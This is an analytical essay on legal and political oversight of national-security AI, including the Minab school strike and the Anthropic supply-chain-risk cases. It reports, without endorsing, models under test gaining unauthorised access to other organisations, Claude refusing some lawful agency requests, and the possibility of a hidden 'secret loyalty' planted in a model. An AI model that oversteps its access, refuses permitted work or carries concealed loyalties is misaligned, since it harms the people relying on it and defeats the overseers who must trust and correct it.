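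The surveillance court has the most direct power to give orders. It can refuse an application or require an agency to change its procedures, and its 2026 ruling on filtering tools shows that it can regulate software. But it deals only with surveillance, so it would not review a system for choosing military targets. Deeks expects the court to ask for a model's training data and error rates when an agency relies on AI to justify watching someone. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) doubts that the judges would ask unprompted. She wants Congress to require them to, and suggests that the court could also examine AI during its yearly review of Section 702.

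Whistleblowers can report only what their jobs let them see. An employee of an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, and a credible complaint then goes to the intelligence committees. This protected route does not cover giving secrets to a journalist, and a whistleblower cannot order anyone to act. The knowledge needed to spot a problem with AI is also split between the agency and its supplier. An analyst sees a model's answers but not how its makers trained it, while an engineer at the supplier may know its weaknesses but not what the agency uses it for. As a result, both may fail to realise that there is anything to report.

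Deeks also sees foreign allies, states and technology companies as potential checks, since they sometimes know about secret programmes because the government needs their help. At the panel, however, she said she had become more pessimistic about the companies, which seemed less interested in ethics than when she began the book. Patel was already sceptical, because AI companies promote the use of their products in national security and often warn against regulation. A supplier can still resist, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its contract limits, but the company then lost access to Pentagon business.

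### Deeks's framework statute and Patel's objections

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute, a law that sets general rules for a whole area of executive activity. It would:

- restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and prescribe how agencies approve them;
- require reports to Congress like those for covert action and risky cyber operations;
- require prompt notice of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution does when a president sends troops into hostilities;
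- prohibit AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons;
- create a joint committee of both houses on AI, with a permanent expert staff.

Patel agrees that reports to Congress would be better than the present system, but she asks what they should contain. A model learns from huge amounts of data and produces a huge number of results. Congress could ask for all the data and results, an inventory, or a demonstration of how the system behaves. Members and their staff may lack the expertise to judge any of it.

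Her most important objection is that notification rules assume separate events. A president sends troops or approves a covert operation on a particular day, so officials can tell when the duty to report begins. An AI system that supports commanders on a battlefield may run day and night and affect many decisions without making any of them alone. On the first day of the war with Iran, for example, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of AI. A duty to notify Congress of each one would have required more than 40 notices an hour, while a duty to report only the system's adoption would have produced a single notice that could not have described any particular strike.

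Patel says Congress will have to define which AI-assisted decisions or incidents warrant a notice. Even for a system that runs continuously, it could choose distinct events, such as giving the system a new purpose, removing a step at which a person approves its output, or discovering a serious error. This would reduce the number of notices, but officials would still decide whether an error was serious, and they cannot report one that nobody has noticed.

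Malik and colleagues propose a narrower rule, for AI that can launch offensive cyber operations without a person approving each attack. Officials would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. The committee could then question the technical staff who reviewed it, because consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false written summary. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption in a classified setting. The rule avoids part of Patel's objection because the duty to notify is triggered by an authorisation, which happens at a definite time. But a single authorisation could cover years of operation, and the objection would then apply again.

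Such a rule would also conflict with existing law in most of the countries they examined. The laws that give a committee access to secrets often forbid it to examine current operations, probably because governments would not otherwise have agreed to share so much.

| Legislative body | Main obstacle to hearing about a current operation |
|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister and the committee must normally agree that the operation is no longer under way |
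| Australian joint intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or planned |
| French intelligence delegation | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German oversight panel | It supervises the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
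| US intelligence committees | They can hear about covert action, but military cyber operations follow separate rules |

Canada has a less rigid rule. A minister can stop the oversight committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues want other countries to adopt this rule and add a duty to notify the committee when an operation starts. The committee would then at least know that the operation existed and could examine it later.

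Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, including how it tests its data and trains its staff. Patel is not optimistic, since agencies could meet this demand with boilerplate. She has more hope for declassification. Congress already requires officials to consider releasing important surveillance-court opinions, and the public has learned a lot from the released versions about programmes that the government once insisted on hiding. Agencies may therefore be able to disclose more about their AI than they usually claim they can.

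### Written rules and their exceptions

Patel quotes Deeks's observation that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own use of national-security AI. A president can usually cancel such rules as easily as a predecessor made them.

President Biden issued the main American rules in October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It allowed the military to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorously testing the system, and only with trained staff supervising it. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and train its operators.

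The 2024 rules also required agencies to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact systems, but did not require them to publish it. Oversight staff had to report to the head of their agency each year and release an unclassified version of the report as far as practicable. Patel thought that agencies or Congress could build on this by publishing summaries of the inventories.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and for a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 cancels NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, though NSPM-11 does not name it.

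Trump's memorandum still requires testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, and makes commanders responsible for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed its promises on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The published text is less specific than the framework and, for instance, contains no separate rule on estimating casualties. The memorandum ordered a new governance policy, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex within 90 days. That period ended on 3 September, and neither the policy nor the revised directive seems to have been made public. Officials may have put detailed limits in the annex, which outsiders cannot read.

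The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it substantially, without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Soldiers need tools that will not stop working during an operation, but these terms also take away much of the leverage Deeks hoped companies might use to restrain the government.

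The Department of Homeland Security loosened its AI rules in a revised directive that took effect in September 2026 and also covers its intelligence units and national-security systems. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult other officials, record the reasons and stay within the law. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. Patel had already noted that chief AI officers are responsible for both promoting AI and checking that it is safe, and at Homeland Security the same person can now also waive the bans.

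Europe's AI rules leave out most national-security uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor. But if police use a spy agency's system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

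Defenders of these exclusions usually argue that EU members keep responsibility for their own national security, and that many states would have refused to sign a convention that covered their spies. National laws and the European Convention on Human Rights also still apply, but they mostly protect people who can find out what has happened to them, and few people would learn that a secret AI system had singled them out.

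### What public inventories reveal

US civilian agencies publish lists of their AI systems, which provide some evidence of how well self-reporting works. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The government had not given the systems permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched entries by title and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand. This let them follow 1,332 systems from 2024 to 2025.

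In 2024 agencies labelled 272 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 228 were in a new "high-impact" class and 44, about one in six, were not. Agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44. They had to justify the change for 16 of them. They classed the other 28 directly as "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18.

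Some of these changes may have been correct, since the government had also revised its definitions, but readers have little way to tell from the entries. The Justice Department used the same sentence to explain all 32 of its entries in the category that required a reason. Two of its offices listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one considered it high-impact.

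Agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of the high-impact uses that had to answer this question. Other operators may also have been trained, since the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank for every system and the Justice Department said all of its training was in progress. The 2025 form also dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, so readers can learn less about human control from the newest list than from the previous one.

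The public lists cover systems outside national security, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses. The lists therefore do not show how many classified systems exist, what they do or whether their number is growing.

Secret inventories may be worse than public ones, because journalists can't spot blank answers in them, or better, because officials can be more candid with readers who hold clearances. A congressional committee could find out by repeating the researchers' comparison on classified records. Agencies would need to keep old versions of the inventories, give each system a permanent number and explain every change of category, as Das and colleagues recommend for the public lists.

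### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Much of its account comes from anonymous officials who took part in an internal Pentagon investigation. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

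There is strong evidence, some of it public, that the building was recognisably a school. It stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) notes that the school had its own website. The investigators said that the military's records still classified the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

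Staff entered this outdated record into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and plan strikes. Staff used to spend hours drawing up a target list, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The resulting list included the school as a recommended target for the first day.

People disagree about how much the AI contributed. Investigators said some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials also blamed the people who had maintained the faulty record, not the AI. These accounts are compatible. The mistake began with human record-keeping, but staff who believed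 the software would catch such mistakes had less reason to look for them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly found some.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting has not shown that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions. Even if a person approved this strike, it matters how long that person had to decide and what they could see, and the public knows neither.

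Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Nobody has published evidence of what Claude did with the school's record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played, according to The Next Web. The supplier of an AI model can therefore know as little about its classified use as the public does.

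Oversight worked poorly in this case. Lawyers normally help approve targets, but no public account describes what they saw. If software drafted the legal case from the same faulty record, a lawyer could have found no inconsistency in the draft. The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of their teams by about 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school. No such review was required, and nobody knows whether one would have revealed the error.

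In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. They were still waiting for an official explanation later that month. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. Officials said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the report was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

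A United Nations fact-finding mission made more public progress than Congress did, although it could not force the Pentagon to hand over records. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and a senior US official said that the country does not target civilians. Most of what the public knows about Maven's part comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

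The Minab case is more a test of the outer black box than the inner one, because investigators could trace the main error to a database without explaining how any model reasoned. Accuracy statistics might not have helped. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, but in Minab the military had located the building correctly and was wrong about who used it. The error was also unusually easy to notice. If an AI system wrongly put someone on a secret watch list, Congress might never learn of the mistake.

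### Secret safety reviews of AI models

The government has also kept some of its work on AI's dangers secret. Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. The deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the review process, according to media reports summarised in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

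Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called these "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Reports describe the framework as private, not classified, although the June order uses a classified test to decide which models it covers. The difference matters because an official who classifies a document must judge that releasing it could damage national security. The White House gave Semafor no explanation for its decision, so outsiders have no security justification to examine.

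Semafor's opinion article *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a case for some secrecy. It accepts that nobody would tolerate secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but argues that no one can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the reviews are really meant to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. In that case, officials would have good reason to hide what they learned and probably the test questions. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who conducts the review or what happens to a model that does badly.

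Secrecy can also make the reviews less effective. Companies that did not attend the briefing may decline to take part because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. The public also had new reason to want reassurance, because on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

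The government's own testers have also become less open. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Closer contact could help a small agency warn the president quickly about a dangerous model. It could also let political staff influence a test result before anyone else sees it. An informal arrangement may also leave Congress with no written instructions to request.

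## How two courts tested the same security claim

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws when it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore brought two cases, and it learned the Pentagon's reasons only after it sued. In August 2026 a judge in California rejected those reasons, and in September an appeals court in Washington accepted them.

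A security justification usually combines four claims:

1. The facts are true.
2. The facts show a threat.
3. The measure is needed, and nothing milder would do.
4. The stated reason is the real one.

Suppose officials shut down a model because, they say, it helped someone attack a water company. The model may not have helped, or it may have supplied only what any textbook contains. Blocking one customer might have been enough. Or the officials may have wanted to punish the developer for something else. These questions need different kinds of evidence. An engineer can test whether a company can switch off a model remotely, but not whether a minister ordered the shutdown out of anger over an interview.

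### Judge Lin's ruling

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains Judge Rita Lin's decision of 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She reviewed President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with the company, and the formal label under section 3252 of title 10. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media.

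Lin first considered Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's sworn statements contradicted him. The company hands over a finished model, which then runs on systems the company cannot access. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and a new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against this account and stopped defending Michael's warning. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to adopt a new version, and that nobody had shown its tests would miss such tampering.

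That reply is less conclusive than her finding about remote control, because a developer might be able to give a future version a secret loyalty that the tests would miss. But the same is true of every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin then asked whether the facts showed the kind of threat Congress had in mind. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a sensitive system. She took this to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic helped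 to fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin wrote that even with "maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting sabotage.

The need for the measure was easier to assess, because the secretary must tell Congress in a notice which milder measures officials considered and why none was available. Hegseth asserted that none was, but he discussed no alternatives in the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees. The Pentagon could have dropped Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions. Its lawyers answered that this would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, but Michael had not mentioned it, and Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors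 could deal with it. The other two orders were even harder to defend. Trump's order covered agencies with no security role, and the government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

Constitutional law helped Anthropic on the question of the government's real motive. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government must prove it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the disputed limits were already in the company's terms. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.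 Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and did not really fear a saboteur.

Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote control. She decided to cancel the label and block the two wider orders, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

### The appeals court's ruling

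Challenges under the other law, section 4713 of title 41, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. On 25 September that court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which a law firm summarises in detail in the National Law Review.

Katsas started from Section 4713's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic objected that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to people with bad motives. Katsas answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. According to passages from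 Anthropic's later petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, he took the word to include simply arranging or controlling how a product works, so that a supplier's actions matter under this law and its motives do not. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the statute she applied, whose references to an "adversary" and to subversion more clearly imply hostility.

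Under this reading, Katsas was more concerned about what Claude might refuse to do on its own than about whether Anthropic could interfere with a running system, the question Lin had examined. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

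Even an honest supplier could cause a failure of this sort. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger without intending sabotage (AFPI). But the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to give it. Lin also found that the two disputed limits were contract promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude might still refuse a lawful order because of its training, but a tester with the right clearance could measure how often that happens. That measurement would be better evidence about the danger than either side's account of its intentions.

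Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had offered the court a milder alternative, which was for the Pentagon to simply stop buying Claude. Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used the model. He doubted that the label had done much extra harm to Anthropic's reputation, because cancelling the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion. His reasoning is stronger on reputation than on the label's reach, since only the label removed Claude from other contractors' military work. The Pentagon would say that it needed that reach because soldiers can also be harmed when a model in a contractor's software fails.

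The majority also thought it was enough for Anthropic to be heard after the decision, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. It treated the missing steps as harmless, reasoning that they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The Pentagon did reaffirm the label on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But the same appeals court had been stricter in August in a case about Hesai, a Chinese company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". In a passage Lin quoted, it refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The different result may be explained by Hegseth's formal finding of an urgent security interest in Anthropic's case, though the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

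Finally, the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon kept seeking a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits. Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses," not its opinions, had led to the exclusion.

The timing gives this some support, because Hegseth had already threatened to apply the label in his ultimatum of 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin had an answer in government lawyers' later statement that the Pentagon would still have worried about tampering if Anthropic had signed. The ultimatum is also consistent with Hegseth using the label as a bargaining tool, rather than out of fear or in retaliation for speech. That motive would weaken the security justification even if Katsas is right that Anthropic's opinions had nothing to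 do with the label.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. For example, a rule against bringing "knives, guns or other objects" into a courtroom does not cover a handkerchief. In the statute, "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so Henderson would limit it to deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation. If it covered every way of controlling a product, the references to hostile and deceptive conduct would be redundant.

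In her view, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under this law, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike, even lawful terms enforced in good faith. According to the National Law Review summary, the majority's reading of supply-chain risk could cover everyday abilities, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay or an app developer's ability to send out updates.

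The textual argument is close. Two points favour Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older section 3252 refers to an "adversary", so it presumably meant to reach more people. It also included "extract data", which a supplier might do without malice. But Henderson's interpretation also gives "any person" a purpose, because the law would still cover an American company or a rogue employee who secretly tampered with a product.

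Her warning about the consequences is stronger. Anyone who makes software arranges and controls how it works, so almost every supplier could meet the majority's definition. Courts could then rarely find that a supplier falls outside it, which makes the claim of a threat much harder to check. Most of the protection against a bad decision would have to come from requiring the Pentagon to consider milder measures and from examining its real reason for acting, and the majority accepted the Pentagon's account on both.

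### How far the wording explains the split

| Claim | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 | Does the wording explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are true | Strict. She compared Michael's memo with Anthropic's sworn account and found no evidence of remote control | Less strict. The Pentagon had enough evidence in Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute | Partly, since each statute made different facts important |
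| They show a threat | Deferential in principle, but she found no reason to suspect covert sabotage | Deferential. A reasonable fear that Claude would not perform was enough | Mostly |
| Nothing milder would do | Strict. She looked for a discussion of alternatives and found only an assertion | Deferential. The judges accepted Hegseth's wish for a clean break | Very little, since both laws require much the same finding |
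| The stated reason is the real one | Strict. The government had to prove it would have acted without the speech, and the memo, posts and email counted against it | Less strict. The judges relied on the history of the relationship and the contract dispute | No, since the same constitutional right applies |

The two courts could therefore disagree about the threat without either being wrong about the law. An honest supplier with inconvenient terms does not count as an adversary who might subvert a system, but it may count as a person who manipulates a product. This difference in wording does not explain why the courts also disagreed about milder measures and the real reason for the government's action.

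Some of that disagreement arose because Lin had to judge three measures, while the appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion under section 4713. Two of the three, Trump's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, went far beyond any danger to military systems, and both men attacked the company's ideology when they announced them. Because those two bans made little sense as protection, it was easier to find a bad motive behind all three measures.

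The war with Iran probably mattered too. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict. But if the Pentagon was wrong about Claude, soldiers also lost a useful tool for no reason.

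Both rulings stand for now. A second article in the National Law Review advises contractors to keep treating the section 4713 exclusion as binding, even though Lin struck down the parallel label. Contractors may not use Claude to perform Pentagon contracts that carry the ban, but Lin's order stops Hegseth from barring them from all dealings with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the ban covers something like payroll software that runs on Claude and serves a contractor's whole workforce.

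### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had misread the statute, let Hegseth bypass the required notice, contradicted the court's precedents on fair procedure, and ignored evidence of retaliation. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company said the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor.

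Seventeen former security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. They stressed that Hegseth had announced the label four days before he signed the formal decision, and called putting the conclusion before the justification "the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The order of events is suspicious but does not prove pretext, because an official may reach a sound conclusion quickly and write down the reasons later.

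On 18 November, the government urged the full court to deny rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

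### Between two precedents

The Supreme Court has treated the government's stated reasons very differently from case to case. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it considered a presidential order that restricted entry to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. As a candidate, Trump had called for a complete shutdown of Muslims entering the country. The government said the order targeted countries that shared too little information for officials to vet their citizens. The Court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority looked at Trump's statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be understood to rest on a legitimate reason. Critics pointed out that the final report on the government's worldwide review was just 17 pages long. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the page count revealed little about its substance.

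In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), also by five votes to four on the decisive point, the Court rejected a reason unrelated to security. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The records showed that he had wanted the question well before that request, and that his staff had looked for a department to make it. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, found that the evidence could have supported adding the question. He sent the decision back only because he found Ross's stated reason contrived.

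Hegseth's decision resembles both cases. Like Ross, he led a department that had to act under a statute and defend a written record. Like Trump in the travel case, he invoked national security, though against an American company rather than to exclude foreigners. Lin relied on the census case and quoted its demand that agencies offer "genuine justifications". She could also read Michael's whole memo, so she did not have to infer its contents from its length. Katsas's deference to the executive was closer to the travel case. But he went further than that case required by concluding that the contract dispute did cause the exclusion, not merely that it could have.

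The census case gives judges a way to examine motives, but this method works best against careless officials. Much of Lin's evidence came from angry social-media posts and an ill-timed email. She distinguished her case from a 2026 ruling, in which a higher court had upheld a different Trump order, partly because that order contained no retaliatory language. An official who kept quiet about wanting to punish a critic would leave a judge much less evidence. Stricter checks on the facts and on whether milder measures were available would help in such a case, because they do not depend on anyone admitting a bad motive.

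### What a government win tells an outsider

A government win in a security case is weaker evidence to outsiders that its claim was sound the more often judges uphold unsound claims. Suppose that 60 of every 100 security claims are sound and that judges uphold 95% of those, or 57. If they also uphold 80% of the 40 unsound claims, the government wins another 32 cases. An upheld claim then has a 57 ÷ 89, or about 64%, chance of being sound, only slightly above the 60% an outsider would have assumed before the trial.

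| How judges decide | Sound claims upheld, out of 60 | Unsound claims upheld, out of 40 | Chance that an upheld claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Uphold 95% of sound and 80% of unsound claims | 57 | 32 | 64% |
| Uphold 95% of sound and 20% of unsound claims | 57 | 8 | 88% |
| Uphold 80% of sound and 20% of unsound claims | 48 | 8 | 86% |

If judges uphold only 20% of unsound claims, a win raises the chance that a claim is sound to 88%. Honest officials should therefore want strict judges, because a win before lenient ones does little to persuade a sceptic. A defeat is informative in either case, since a rejected claim would have a 73% chance of being unsound with lenient judges and a 91% chance with strict ones.

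These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, since outsiders rarely learn whether a secret claim was true. They also apply only if the judges are deciding whether the claim is sound, whereas the D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth had acted within his authority and that his fear was reasonable. Someone can accept both conclusions and still doubt that Claude would have failed in an operation.

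Defenders of deference would object that strict judges who catch more unsound claims will probably also reject more sound ones. In the last row of the table, a government win is still much stronger evidence of a sound claim than it is under the lenient judges, but the government loses 12 sound cases out of 60 instead of three. Each loss could expose people to a real danger. The risk is smaller where the government has another way to protect itself. If Lin was wrong about Anthropic, the Pentagon could still have stopped buying Claude. But if a judge wrongly lifted an order that was keeping a dangerous model off the market, attackers might be using the model before an appeal could begin.

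## Ways to check a secret justification without publishing it

Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with Anthropic's sworn account because she had both. In many security cases the government's opponent never sees the evidence, and sometimes the judge doesn't either. At least twice, the US Supreme Court has accepted an important security claim, and records found decades later cast doubt on it.

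### Two claims that later records undermined

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The trial court ordered the government to give it the report so it could decide whether the report contained secrets. When the government refused again, the court treated its negligence as proven and ruled for the widows.

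In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts' award to the widows without having seen the report. The decision formally established the "state secrets" privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit on security grounds. The widows settled for $50,000 less than the original award, according to Inside the Air Force (2003).

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, as the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* recounts. In early 2000, 47 years after the ruling, she learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered the one on the crash. The families told the Supreme Court in 2003 that the report contained "nothing approaching a 'military secret'" and that the Air Force's sworn statements had been false.

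A federal appeals court read the statements differently. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Ruggero Aldisert noted that the Air Force had objected to disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". He thought "its" most naturally referred to the plane, a B-29 bomber, and the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. If so, the Air Force had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which an accident report would normally discuss. Aldisert also listed details in the accident report that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the need for a plane that could fly above 20,000 feet.

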